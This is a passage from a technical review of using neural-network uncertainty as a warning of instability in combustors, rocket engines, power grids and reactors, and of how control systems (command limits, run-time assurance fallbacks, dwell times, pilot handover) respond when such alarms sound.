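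Unlike a drone in a one-minute flight, a plant also changes slowly over months. McCartney, Sengupta and Juniper (2021), in *Reducing Uncertainty in the Onset of Combustion Instabilities Using Dynamic Pressure Information*, note that worn parts and deposits in the fuel nozzles shift the conditions at which a combustor becomes unstable. If the network's inputs do not reflect these changes, its uncertainty stays the same while the stability limit moves closer. If the inputs do reflect them, the uncertainty may rise slowly for months without any danger. The test data should therefore come from later months than the training data, and preferably from other machines of the same type.

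### A burner with a measured stability margin

In a combustion chamber, a small change in the flame's heat output sends out a pressure wave. The wave reflects off the walls, returns to the flame and changes the heat output again. If the flame releases extra heat while the pressure is high, it adds energy to the wave. The oscillation grows when the wave gains more energy than it loses. This feedback loop is inside the plant, and the controller affects its stability by setting the fuel and air flows.

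The oscillation can grow very fast. If the flame adds slightly more energy than the chamber loses, so that the oscillation's energy grows by 1% per cycle, that energy doubles in 70 cycles. This takes 0.3 seconds in a small laboratory burner oscillating at 230 cycles a second, and 7 milliseconds in a rocket chamber oscillating at 10,000 cycles a second.

In *Bayesian Machine Learning for the Prognosis of Combustion Instabilities from Noise*, Sengupta, Rasmussen and Juniper (2020) directly measured how close a burner was to instability. They ran a flame inside a steel tube at 900 combinations of fuel mixture, flow rate, fuel-to-air ratio and outlet size. At each combination, they recorded the flame's noise, then played a short pulse of sound from a loudspeaker and measured how long it took to fade. A longer decay time means a smaller stability margin. They therefore had a measured margin at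 many fixed distances from the limit, which most of the simulator and flight studies lacked.

They trained ten networks to predict the decay time from 0.3 seconds of ordinary noise, without the pulse. On operating points left out of training, the typical error was about 0.025 seconds, while the longest decay times were around 0.35 seconds. The predicted decay time indicates how close the burner is to instability, and the spread among the ten predictions indicates how uncertain that estimate is.

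On measured data, the error bars widened as the burner approached instability. An uncertainty alarm would rely on this relation, but Sengupta and colleagues attribute the widening to a shortage of data. Only 13 of the roughly 720 training points had decay times above 0.3 seconds. More data from that region should narrow the error bars, even though the burner would be just as close to instability. Removing data from a very stable region should likewise widen the error bars there.

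Training the networks to predict decay time may also have contributed. The decay time is 1 divided by the decay rate, so a small error δ in the rate changes a decay time τ by about τ²δ. The same uncertainty about the rate therefore produces an error bar about 49 times as wide for a decay time of 0.35 seconds as for one of 0.05 seconds. An engineer could check this by training the networks to predict the rate instead.

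Real plants also have little data near their limits because operators avoid running there. Uncertainty may therefore often rise as a plant approaches instability, but it will also rise during a rare start-up procedure or with an unusual fuel. The predicted decay time distinguishes these cases, and the uncertainty can then set the safety allowance. For example, suppose the alarm sounds when the upper end of the 95% interval for the decay time passes 0.3 seconds. A prediction of 0.25 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an upper end of 0.27 and no alarm, but a standard deviation of 0.04 raises the upper end to 0.33 and triggers the alarm.

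The researchers compared the networks with two standard precursors of combustion instability. One was the Hurst exponent, which describes how the typical change in a signal grows with the time between readings and falls towards zero for a regular oscillation. The other was the rate at which the signal's autocorrelation fades with increasing lag, which is related to the lag-1 measure used on drones. Both moved in the expected direction, but with a lot of scatter. The autocorrelation measure also came close to its danger value at several operating points where the burner was very stable.

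This comparison somewhat favours the networks, because they were trained on this burner and the test points lay among the training points on the same grid of settings. The two precursors need no training data, and the researchers expect their networks not to work on a different machine.

### Forecasting when a combustor will become unstable

Most precursors indicate that instability is near but not when it will begin. McCartney and colleagues trained a network to forecast the probability that a combustor will be unstable at a chosen moment up to a second ahead. They define instability as pressure swings above a set threshold.

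The network's inputs are the current operating conditions, the planned conditions at the chosen moment, the time until then, and a summary of the latest 0.16 seconds of pressure readings. Repeating the calculation for successive moments along the planned path gives a curve of probability against time. The forecast onset is the moment when this curve passes a threshold that the researchers set on separate data.

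The tests used 12 neural networks to approximate Bayesian inference. Training pulled each network's weights towards its own set of random values. The forecast was the average of the networks' predictions, and the standard deviation of those predictions was used to judge whether to trust it.

Both test systems provided measured data. One was a ring-shaped laboratory combustor with 12 burners, fuelled by hydrogen and methane. In 30 runs at three power levels, the researchers changed the air flow over 20 or 60 seconds, making the mixture leaner or richer until the combustor became unstable. The onset of instability depended partly on wall temperature, which differed between the fast and slow runs. The researchers trained and tuned the networks on runs at the lowest and highest powers and tested them on runs at the middle one.

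The forecasts were poor without the wall temperature, but adding the pressure signal made up for its absence. Within 0.7 seconds of the forecast moment, the networks with pressure did better than those with temperature. Their error in the predicted onset time also fell as instability approached, whereas it hardly changed for the networks without pressure readings.

The other system was a set of full-scale prototype combustors with instruments similar to those on a working engine. Small differences between the prototypes changed the conditions at which each became unstable. The researchers left all data from some prototypes out of training and tested the method on those, so the results showed whether it worked on a new machine of the same design.

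In McCartney and colleagues' tests, the best networks predicted the onset of instability 0.2 seconds ahead with about 45% less error than predictions from operating conditions alone. Their abstract describes this as error in onset time, but they measured error in the engine core speed (rotation rate) at which instability began. All the prototypes followed the same ramp, so errors in time and speed should correspond closely if the speed changed steadily. The percentage does not show whether the predictions are accurate enough for a controller to use.

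More than half of that improvement came from knowing whether instability had already begun, and the rest came from the detailed pressure pattern. A network given only the operating conditions and a yes-or-no signal for whether the combustor was already unstable had an error about 27% lower than one given the operating conditions alone. (The best networks' error was 45% below the baseline and 25% below this network's, and 0.55/0.75 is 0.73.) If the operating conditions suggest that instability should have begun by now, knowing that it has not is enough to correct the forecast.

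The pressure readings helped only with short-range forecasts, which came too late for a human operator to act on. For forecasts more than half a second ahead, two of the three versions with pressure readings did worse than networks given only the operating conditions. The readings no longer carried useful information that far ahead, and the networks could not ignore them completely because training pulled their weights towards random values.

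The study claims that its forecasts are more informative than common precursor methods, but its tests compare networks with different inputs, and it does not report detection or false-alarm rates for the precursors. The burner experiment is the more direct comparison.

Those precursors also raise a problem for an alarm based on widening uncertainty, because several of them rely on the pressure signal becoming more regular, and so easier to predict, as instability approaches. A network that predicts the next few pressure readings would become more accurate relative to the size of the swings. The same happens in the one-number loop from earlier, where the variance of the one-step forecast falls from 75% of the signal's variance to 2% as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. An engineer monitoring such a network would have to look for uncertainty that shrinks relative to the signal.

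### Unfamiliar inputs and failed sensors

McCartney and colleagues showed how the uncertainty changed in one example run, using a forecast made half a second before instability. With the original data, the standard deviation of the predicted probability at the onset was 0.04. It rose to 0.11 when they changed the planned path to a combination of operating conditions that the network had not been trained on, and to 0.17 when they instead added artificial noise to the pressure readings.

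The added noise changed the recording but not the combustor, so the larger of the two rises in uncertainty had nothing to do with stability. It would give a controller good reason to distrust the forecast, but an operator who took it as a sign of approaching instability would be wrong.

*Forecasting Thermoacoustic Instabilities in Liquid Propellant Rocket Engines* (Sengupta, Waxenegger-Wilfing and colleagues, 2021) found much the same with a simulated sensor failure in a rocket thrust chamber. The measurements came from a research chamber in Germany that burns hydrogen and liquid oxygen and produces about 24 kilonewtons of thrust, comparable to a small upper-stage engine. The data covered five runs of 50 or 90 seconds, each with two instabilities. The researchers tuned the networks on one run. They then tested them on each of the other four in turn, training on the remaining three each time.

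An ensemble of 25 networks forecast the size of the pressure swings half a second ahead. The forecast's uncertainty combined the disagreement among the networks with a fixed amount of noise. The table gives the forecast error in the seconds around each change to instability.

| Inputs, besides the planned fuel and oxygen flows | Error around the onset (bar) |
|---|---|
| None: assume the swings stay the same size | 0.213 |
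| Chamber pressure and fuel mixture | 0.163 |
| Current swings and their frequencies | 0.155 |
| All of these, plus injector temperatures and pressures | 0.141 |
| The same full set, with a short history | 0.131 |

(The first row is a simple baseline that also ignores the planned flows.)

Chamber pressure and fuel mixture gave good forecasts because every run followed the same schedule and became unstable near the same operating point. The extra sensors still reduced the error by about 14%, and adding a short history of the readings brought the total reduction to about a fifth. The researchers conclude that the networks anticipated all the instabilities with varying accuracy, but they report forecast errors, not a false-alarm rate. Even if an alarm had caught all eight instabilities in the four test runs, its true miss rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

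On these new runs, the estimated uncertainty was about the right size. Roughly 68% of the observations fell within one standard deviation of the forecast and nearly all within three, as expected for normally distributed errors. However, the most accurate networks scored slightly worse on a combined measure of the forecast and its uncertainty. Sengupta and colleagues explain that adding inputs can increase model uncertainty. An interval may therefore widen only because an engineer has connected more sensors.

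The test runs were new to the networks but followed a familiar schedule. To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers replaced an optical sensor's signal with noise for 30 seconds, imitating a probe covered in ice. Model uncertainty rose sharply and made up almost all of the total uncertainty. The forecasts became much less accurate but remained reasonable. As with the noisy pressure readings, the higher uncertainty indicated a problem with the inputs. The simulated fault could not have affected the combustion.

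An earlier study of the same chamber, *Early Detection of Thermoacoustic Instabilities in a Cryogenic Rocket Thrust Chamber* (2020), used a warning signal without an uncertainty estimate. The signal predicted six of eight instabilities 0.2 seconds ahead, with a low probability of false alarms. With so few events, the true detection rate could be from about 35% to 97%. The researchers were already exploring Bayesian networks because they expected ordinary networks to be overconfident with unfamiliar inputs.

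### Screening operating conditions on a power grid

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. Inverters can interact with each other and with the grid to cause oscillations or even blackouts. Engineers can calculate whether a grid is stable under one operating condition, but a large grid may have more than a billion such conditions.

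Humblot-Renaux, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Stability Analysis of IBR-dominated Power System with Neural Networks*, trained networks to do most of this screening. The networks take the voltage and the two components of power flow from each inverter and output the probability that the grid would recover from a small disturbance. The networks assess stability in advance, so the study has no alarm during operation and no lead time.

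They average the outputs of 100 networks and apply two thresholds. They classify a case as stable if the average is above the upper threshold and unstable if it is below the lower one, and they run a full simulation if it falls between the two. An average near 0.5 can mean that the networks disagree or that each of them is unsure, and both are reasons to simulate the case.

They choose the thresholds using held-out cases. The lower threshold is the highest value that rejects no stable case, and the upper threshold is the lowest value that accepts no unstable case. If less than 20% of the cases fall between the two and are set aside, they raise the upper threshold to reach 20%. Raising it reduces the risk of calling an unstable condition stable, which is the more dangerous error.

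| Grid and method | Correct "stable" verdicts, nothing set aside | Correct "stable" verdicts, uncertain cases set aside | Share set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inverter, single network | 95.1% | 99.96% | 27% |
| One inverter, 100 networks | 99.2% | 100% | 21% |
| Two inverters, single network | 98.1% | 96.9% | 29% |
| Two inverters, 100 networks | 99.2% | 100% | 20% |

The test for one inverter covered 3.2 million simulated conditions, of which about 1.1 million were stable. At 99.2% rather than 100%, the ensemble would pass roughly 8,600 unstable conditions as stable. The single network's results are averages over 30 training runs that varied widely, and its low figure for two inverters is probably due to one or two runs that failed badly.

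Setting cases aside takes computing time, but the researchers estimate that 10,000 conditions with two inverters would take 4.5 hours, compared with 22.6 hours to simulate them all.

In this study, uncertainty was highest along the boundary between stable and unstable conditions, where neighbouring training cases have different labels. It would fall again beyond the boundary, where the networks agree that the grid is unstable. An alarm based on uncertainty alone could therefore switch off as the grid became more unstable, so an engineer would also need the predicted probability.

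The test conditions were new, but they came from the same ranges of voltage and power as the training data, and grid strength was the same throughout. Grid strength was not an input to the networks, so if a power line failed and weakened the connection, they would give the same answer with the same confidence, as the drone ensemble would with worn motors.

The data behind the table are simulated, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also tested two conditions on real converters in a laboratory. The single network had classified both as stable, with probabilities of 0.978 and 0.999, while the ensemble's averages of 0.324 and 0.783 fell between its thresholds. The converters began to oscillate. The researchers had picked these two cases because the single network got them wrong, so the tests illustrate the method but don't measure how often it succeeds.

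### Data coverage in a simulated reactor

*Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins* (Wang, Lin and Dinh, 2023) tested whether a network's uncertainty shows when its output is wrong. The networks were designed for a system that recommends actions to reactor operators. Each one estimates the highest temperature inside the fuel, which no sensor measures directly, from readings such as coolant flow and pump speed. Its uncertainty indicates whether the training data cover the current situation well enough for the estimate to be reliable, but the network does not forecast instability.

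All the data came from a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. In each simulated accident, one of two coolant pumps slowed down, and in most, the other pump then sped up to compensate.

The researchers classified a reading as covered if the network's uncertainty was below a threshold. To check the classification, they counted the reading as truly covered if the estimated temperature differed from the simulated one by less than a second threshold. They first set each threshold so that 99% of the training readings fell below it.

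| Network and test accidents | Large errors classified as covered | Small errors classified as uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network with dropout, all three test sets | 125 of 6,376 (2%) | 197 of 4,295 (5%) |
| Same network, accidents similar to training | 79 of 79 (100%) | 5 of 2,589 (0.2%) |
| Recurrent ensemble, thresholds from training | 978 of 8,129 (12%) | 459 of 3,449 (13%) |
| Recurrent ensemble, thresholds tuned on the test set | 3 of 5,805 (0.05%) | 86 of 5,773 (1.5%) |

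(The total number of large errors changes between the last two rows because the tuning also changed the definition of a large error.)

Across all three test sets, the simple network's uncertainty tracked its error well. But in accidents similar to those it had trained on, its uncertainty flagged none of the 79 large errors. These errors were all below 5°C, so they may not have mattered much. The overall result was good mainly because uncertainty distinguished familiar accidents from unfamiliar ones. Within the familiar group, it was little help in identifying which estimates were wrong.

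The most unfamiliar accidents were those in which the other pump did not speed up. Similarly, if operators always intervene in the real plant records used for training, the network will be uncertain when nobody does, and its uncertainty may then usefully coincide with danger.

Wang and colleagues tested the recurrent ensemble on more complicated accidents, for which thresholds from the training data were not good enough. They then set the limit for a large error at 1.5°C but kept the uncertainty threshold from training. With these settings, the ensemble caught every large error but rejected 31% of the good estimates. Raising the uncertainty threshold well beyond any uncertainty seen in training gave the figures in the last row.

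Those figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 14 accidents they used for scoring. They advise caution about thresholds so far above the training values. On a real reactor, the fuel temperature would be unknown, so an engineer could tune the threshold this way only by relying on the simulation.

### Disruptions in fusion devices

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the plasma suddenly escapes and can damage the device. Forecasting disruptions resembles forecasting combustion instability. Recent work on disruptions includes *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (2026), on the ADITYA tokamak, and *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (2026).

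*Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025) uses ensembles for a related task, identifying how well the plasma is currently confined. The uncertainty is about the plasma's present state, so it would not by itself give advance warning of a disruption.

*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on predicting disruptions at HL-3, a new fusion tokamak whose data also drift. On a new device, many safe plasmas will differ from the network's training data. A test of uncertainty as a warning should therefore compare plasmas that disrupt with safe ones that differ from it just as much.

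### The plant studies side by side

| System | Role of the network | Role of uncertainty | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory burner, Sengupta and colleagues | Predicts how long a disturbance takes to fade | Qualifies the prediction | Measured at 900 operating points | Uncertainty rose near instability, where training data were scarce |
| Laboratory and full-scale combustors, McCartney and colleagues | Forecasts the probability of instability up to 1 second ahead | Shows whether to trust the forecast | Measured, with two artificially altered inputs | Error in predicted onset about 45% lower at 0.2 seconds; uncertainty rose for both altered inputs |
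| Rocket thrust chamber, Sengupta and colleagues | Forecasts the size of pressure swings 0.5 seconds ahead | Gives a range around the forecast | Measured in five runs, with one simulated sensor failure | Range about the right size on new runs; uncertainty rose sharply when the sensor failed |
| Power grid with inverters, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | Judges whether an operating condition is stable | Selects cases for full simulation | Simulated, with two laboratory cases | Correct "stable" verdicts rose from 99.2% to 100% with 20–21% of cases set aside |
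| Sodium-cooled reactor, Wang and colleagues | Estimates a fuel temperature that sensors cannot measure | Shows whether the training data cover the situation | Simulated | Tracked error across different accidents, but missed all 79 large errors in familiar ones with dropout |

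## What the control system does when the alarm sounds

An alarm makes a control loop safer only if it changes the commands that reach the plant. The right change depends on why the uncertainty rose, which may not be clear from the uncertainty reading alone. Removing the network's commands helps if the network is issuing bad ones in unfamiliar conditions, but it could cause a crash if the commands are compensating for damage to the plant.

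### Fading out a learned correction

The gentlest response is to reduce the learned command gradually while a conventional controller keeps running. *Learning dynamics for improving control of overactuated flying systems* (Zhang, Brunner and colleagues, 2020) tests this on a four-kilogram flying vehicle with six tilting arms. The vehicle is called overactuated because its twelve propellers and six tilt motors are far more actuators than it needs to control its position and orientation. It can hover while tilted, but the propellers disturb each other's airflow in ways that are hard to model.

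A conventional controller calculates the force and turning moment that the vehicle needs. A Gaussian process, rather than a neural network, predicts how far the actual turning moment will differ from the commanded one, and the vehicle adds a correction to cancel the difference. The team trained the Gaussian process on 100 data points from smooth pitching flights. In flights of the same kind, the correction cut the median tracking error by 43% about one axis and 65% about another, but did not reduce it about the third.

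The vehicle takes the largest of the Gaussian process's standard deviations, σ, and calculates

β = 1/(1 + e^(−κ(σ − σ_th))),

which is close to 0 when σ is well below the threshold σ_th and close to 1 when it is well above. The constant κ sets how sharply β changes near the threshold. At each update,

new correction = aβ × previous correction + (1 − β) × calculated correction,

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. When β is near 0, the vehicle uses the calculated correction in full. When β is near 1, it ignores the calculated correction and shrinks the previous one by the factor a.

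Zhang and colleagues chose the constants by hand. With invented values of σ_th = 0.4, κ = 50 and a = 0.9, a σ of 0.27 leaves the correction almost unchanged. If σ jumps to 0.5, the correction halves in about seven updates and settles at 6% of the calculated value. At the threshold, the correction still settles at 91% of the calculated value, because each update carries over part of the previous one. It falls to half only when σ reaches about 0.45.

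To test the check, the team commanded a sudden 40-degree roll from hover. The required commands were far from the training data, and the standard deviation for the turning moment about the vehicle's vertical axis rose from 0.27 to 0.5. The vehicle filtered the correction towards zero and stayed stable. When the team repeated the roll without the check, the vehicle became unstable.

This comparison shows that a bad learned correction can destabilise a loop, and that the uncertainty rose early enough for the check to prevent this. But it includes only one flight with the check and one without, and removing the correction also removed the cause of the instability. A general warning would have to work when something else is the cause, such as a worn motor. The only inputs to this fixed Gaussian process are the commanded force and turning moment, so slower motors would raise σ only if they made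 those commands unfamiliar.

Zhang and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate for the experiment. An unfamiliar manoeuvre can raise σ even when the correction is good, and the check would then discard a useful correction. They acknowledge that when the correction is filtered out, the vehicle cannot track better than it would under the conventional controller alone.

### When the loop depends on the learned command

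Fading out the correction worked because the conventional controller could keep the vehicle stable without it. Suppose instead that a plant multiplies its deviation x by 1.2 at each step, a conventional controller subtracts 0.1x and a network subtracts 0.5x. Together they reduce the deviation to 0.6 of its previous value at each step, but without the network it grows by 10% per step and doubles about every seven steps. The loop becomes unstable once the fade has removed more than 80% of the network's command, so fading out the network in response to the alarm would cause the loss of control the alarm was meant to prevent.

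NASA's F-15 faced a milder version of this situation during its flights with reduced stability. At the largest simulated failure that the pilot flew with the network on, the aircraft would have remained stable without the network's commands, but it would have tolerated less than half the drop in gain that it could with them.

If a network learns during operation, the engineer can freeze its weights, which stops the learning and keeps the current correction. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, gives a reason to do this even in normal operation: once the controls are moving very little, sensor noise can dominate the data and corrupt what the system has learned. Freezing is a poor response if the weights are already wrong, or if the plant is still changing and the network needs to adapt.

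Before choosing between these responses, an engineer should calculate the stability margin with the learned command at full strength, at half strength and switched off, for every fault the system is meant to survive. If the loop is unstable with the command switched off, the alarm should trigger some other response.

### Command limits on the F-15

Capping the learned command keeps some of its benefit and needs no uncertainty estimate. The moving window on the F-15 network's commands worked this way. According to Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, the team added the window because the network ran in a processor with no backup. They worried most about a hardover, a command that moves a control surface rapidly and holds it there.

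The original safeguard switched off the network when a measured quantity, such as roll rate or acceleration, left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, it acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, it never acted because the sideways acceleration stayed just within its limit. The moving window held the pitch-up case to about 2.3 g because it limited the command itself, before the aircraft could respond.

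The published settings kept the network's pitch command, an angular acceleration, within a tight window. With one tail surface frozen two degrees from its normal position, the window size was 52 degrees per second squared, and the window could move by 60 degrees per second squared each second. If 52 is the distance from the centre to each edge, a runaway command could jump by that amount at once, but could gain only 6 more in the next tenth of a second. If the command was still at the edge after that tenth of a second, the aircraft reverted to conventional control. For roll and yaw, the wait was a quarter of a second. The network also stopped learning as soon as its command reached the edge.

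Larson and colleagues tested the limits by simulating a hardover every half-second during each manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. In one case, where the canards responded in the wrong direction, the window kept the peak at about 2.5 g. Without it, the peak was 11 g, and the loads on the forward fuselage were more than twice the design limit.

In a few simulations the window was too strict and switched off the network almost immediately or in the middle of a manoeuvre. This happened with the largest failures, when help was most needed. Those runs used pre-programmed stick movements. The problem went away when the team used recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the reduced stability.

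A limit on how fast a command can change also adds delay. If a network damps an oscillation with a smooth wave of commands whose fastest change is twice the permitted rate, the limiter turns it into a triangular wave that lags by about 38 degrees of the cycle. That is nearly as much as the F-15's measured phase margins with the network on. The lag affects only the network's share of the command, so it can't simply be subtracted from the margin. But larger oscillations require faster commands, so the lag appears when the oscillation is already large.

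The window cannot detect a command that is wrong but changes slowly, and an uncertainty estimate could help with such commands. Neither safeguard described by Larson and colleagues used the error band from NASA's confidence tool.

### Slowing down

The control system can also lower the permitted speed, tilt or turn rate, which brings the plant back towards the conditions in the network's training data. For a drone entering a fast spin, limiting the spin rate would also remove the cause of the instability, if the limit took effect before the oscillations grew.

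Slowing down can itself be dangerous. An aeroplane's wings and control surfaces lose effectiveness as its speed falls, so a sudden speed restriction during a steep climb could bring it close to a stall. The alarm may also clear while the fault remains. If a drone with worn motors returns to a gentle hover, the predictions of an ensemble of networks will agree again, although the motors are as slow as before. The restriction should therefore stay in place until someone has inspected the drone, or at least until a measure of oscillation has returned to its healthy baseline.

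### Switching to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance replaces the learned controller completely when a monitor detects trouble. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, well-tested controller protects a more capable but less predictable one. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies it to learned components, which may then behave unexpectedly without endangering the whole system.

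The usual reference for aircraft is ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). In its design, software first checks the incoming data for invalid or inconsistent values. A monitor then compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the learned controller's commands, with a trigger threshold. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a fallback controller and a switch passes on that controller's commands instead. The monitor may return control to the learned controller once its behaviour is acceptable again.

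The trigger threshold lies inside wider safety limits, and the fallback has to keep the aircraft within those limits. If the aircraft crosses them, run-time assurance has failed. The standard therefore allows an aircraft to rely on run-time assurance only in states where a monitor can detect the problem and a fallback can recover from it.

A small example shows how to find the states from which a fallback can recover. Suppose a plant follows x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), and its actuator limits u to between −1 and 1. From x = 4, the strongest possible correction takes x to 3.8, then 3.56, and eventually back to zero. From x = 5.5, it takes x to 5.6, then 5.72, and x keeps growing. At x = 5, the correction only just cancels the growth, so the actuator's limit prevents any fallback from recovering from x = 5 or above.

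The monitor's threshold has to be lower than 5 because x keeps changing while the monitor and switch operate. The table assumes the worst case, in which the learned controller pushes the plant outward at full strength until the fallback takes over.

| Steps before the fallback takes over | Threshold must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | no safe threshold |

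With a four-step delay, a runaway command could take the plant from its target to an unrecoverable state before the fallback acted. The F-15's original safeguard had a similar weakness, since the acceleration kept rising after the safeguard switched off the network.

Damage can also shrink the set of recoverable states. If it raises the plant's growth factor from 1.2 to 1.3, the dividing line falls from 5 to 3.3, and a threshold calculated for the healthy plant may be too high. Uncertainty could therefore be used more modestly, to adjust the threshold rather than trigger the switch. In the example with a two-step delay, an engineer could set the threshold at 1.8 when uncertainty is normal and at 1 when it is high, so that the fallback takes over sooner when there is less reason to trust the calculation. ASTM permits thresholds that change during operation but warns that they may be imprecise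 and need an extra safety margin.

### Switching back and forth

A loop can be stable under either of two controllers and still become unstable if control passes between them too often. In an invented example, each controller halves a drone's tilt and turn rate at every step, but also turns some of one into the other:

- learned controller: new tilt = 0.5 × tilt + 2 × turn rate; new turn rate = 0.5 × turn rate
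- fallback: new tilt = 0.5 × tilt; new turn rate = 0.5 × turn rate + 2 × tilt

Under either controller alone, a disturbance may grow at first but then dies away. If the controllers instead alternate at each step, starting from a tilt of 1 and no turn rate, one step of the fallback gives a tilt of 0.5 and a turn rate of 2. One step of the learned controller then gives a tilt of 4.25 and a turn rate of 1. Each switch comes just after the disturbance has grown and before it can die away.

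| Steps with each controller before switching | Long-run change in the disturbance per full cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.5 |
| 2 | × 4.1 |
| 3 | × 2.3 |
| 4 | × 1.01 |
| 5 | × 0.39 |

A minimum dwell time keeps each controller in charge for at least a set period. Here, five steps are enough to keep the loop stable, even if the switching is irregular. But the rule could also delay an urgent switch to the fallback. The engineer can avoid this by applying the minimum only to the fallback. In this example, six steps in the fallback are then enough for stability, and the alarm can still trigger a switch to the fallback at any moment. The fallback must be safe to stay in for that long.

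A single switch can also jolt the plant. Many conventional controllers add up past errors to remove a steady offset, and a sum left over from earlier in the flight could make the fallback's first command far too large. Engineers avoid this by matching the fallback's stored values to the current command before the fallback takes over. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful jolts of this kind but only recommends against frequent switching. On the F-15, the pilot set limits of 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways on the disturbance from switching off the network in steady flight.

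### Fitting the response into the warning time

Detection, switching and recovery all have to fit within the lead time. If uncertainty crosses its threshold when a drone is level but rolling at a steady 205 degrees per second, the drone will pass 90 degrees in 0.44 seconds, the average warning in the 2026 drone study. Waiting 100 milliseconds to confirm the alarm takes 23% of that time. In this example, the fallback is assumed to slow the roll by 1,000 degrees per second every second. The table also shows a faster roll of 360 degrees per second, at which the drone would pass 90 degrees in 0.25 seconds.

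| Stage | Time | Angle covered at 205°/s | Angle covered at 360°/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing the readings | 25 ms | 5° | 9° |
| Confirming the alarm | 100 ms | 21° | 36° |
| Calculating the response | 24 ms | 5° | 9° |
| Starting the fallback | 20 ms | 4° | 7° |
| Stopping the roll | 205 ms or 360 ms | 21° | 65° |
| Total | 374 ms or 529 ms | 56° | 126° |

(These are illustrative figures, except that 24 milliseconds is the longest that Zhang and colleagues' vehicle took to calculate a correction.)

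The slower roll stops at 56 degrees, well short of the limit. The faster one passes 90 degrees before the fallback stops it. Without the 100-millisecond wait, it would stop just below 90 degrees. A time budget based on the average warning time can therefore seem sufficient but fail in the most violent cases. The engineer should base it on the shortest warning times in the test flights.

The F-15's window limits the command as soon as the command reaches the edge, which makes it safer to wait before deciding whether to switch off the network. An uncertainty alarm could similarly cap the learned command at the first high reading and switch to the fallback only if the high readings persist.

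### Handing over to a person

A person can serve as the fallback if there is enough time. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural network controller and a safety pilot who takes over when the controller behaves badly. They say this arrangement is common in flight tests of autonomous vehicles. They also describe a learning autopilot with two layers of protection: an automatic fallback and a pilot who can disengage the system or take the controls.

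Handing control to a person makes matters worse when the failure develops faster than the person can react. If a drone's swings double every 0.3 seconds, they grow tenfold in the second it takes someone to react. The person also becomes part of the closed loop and can sustain an oscillation, as one F-15 pilot did when a tail surface was frozen in place. A handover is better suited to a drone hesitating in front of an obstacle, or a plant drifting towards its limit over several minutes, than to an unstable attitude loop.

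### What the standards ask of a monitor

The 2021 edition of standard F3269, which ASTM lists as active, is mainly for drones but may also apply to crewed aircraft. It requires the monitor to continuously evaluate the aircraft's behaviour or commands and detect signs that the aircraft will leave its safe state. The monitor must then choose a suitable fallback and be able to return control later. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate in the aircraft's specification but doesn't give a figure.

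None of its nine requirements for the monitor mentions a network's uncertainty. An engineer could include uncertainty as one of several signals, but would have to show that it is reliable enough. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and fallback need the level of assurance that the function they protect would have needed without them. An ensemble's variance comes from networks that usually lack that assurance. Tilt, acceleration and autocorrelation are easier to justify because simple, checkable software can calculate them from the sensor readings.

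Several monitors can also trigger different responses at once. High uncertainty might trigger a return to conventional control while a collision monitor triggers an immediate climb. The standard requires a rule for choosing between them. NASA slides on the drone research that led to the standard describe such rules, which put safety above the mission in some situations, and human life above the vehicle.

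European rules are still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for artificial intelligence in November 2025, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthiness. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA has yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

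In June 2026 the agency also extended its separate concept paper to cover reinforcement learning and Level 3, which it calls advanced automation. These additions matter for learned controllers, which engineers often train by reinforcement learning and which may issue commands without a person's approval.

*CoDANN II*, an earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, is more relevant to uncertainty alarms. It has sections on detecting unfamiliar inputs, monitoring a network during operation, and estimating and validating the network's uncertainty. Its case study is a network that detects other aircraft visually, so the uncertainty concerns what is in the sky rather than how stable the aircraft is.

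EASA's approach also relies on defining the conditions in which a network is meant to work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that the agency gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the network. The choice of conditions is crucial for a stability warning, because a drone with worn motors can stay within a definition that lists only speeds and tilts until it becomes unstable. Adding how quickly the motors must respond lets a monitor check that directly.

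According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act applies directly to motor vehicles and civil aviation only in limited ways, and relies on the laws for those sectors to introduce AI requirements. Any duty for a carmaker to monitor a learned controller would therefore come mainly from vehicle regulations.

### Systems in use or close to it

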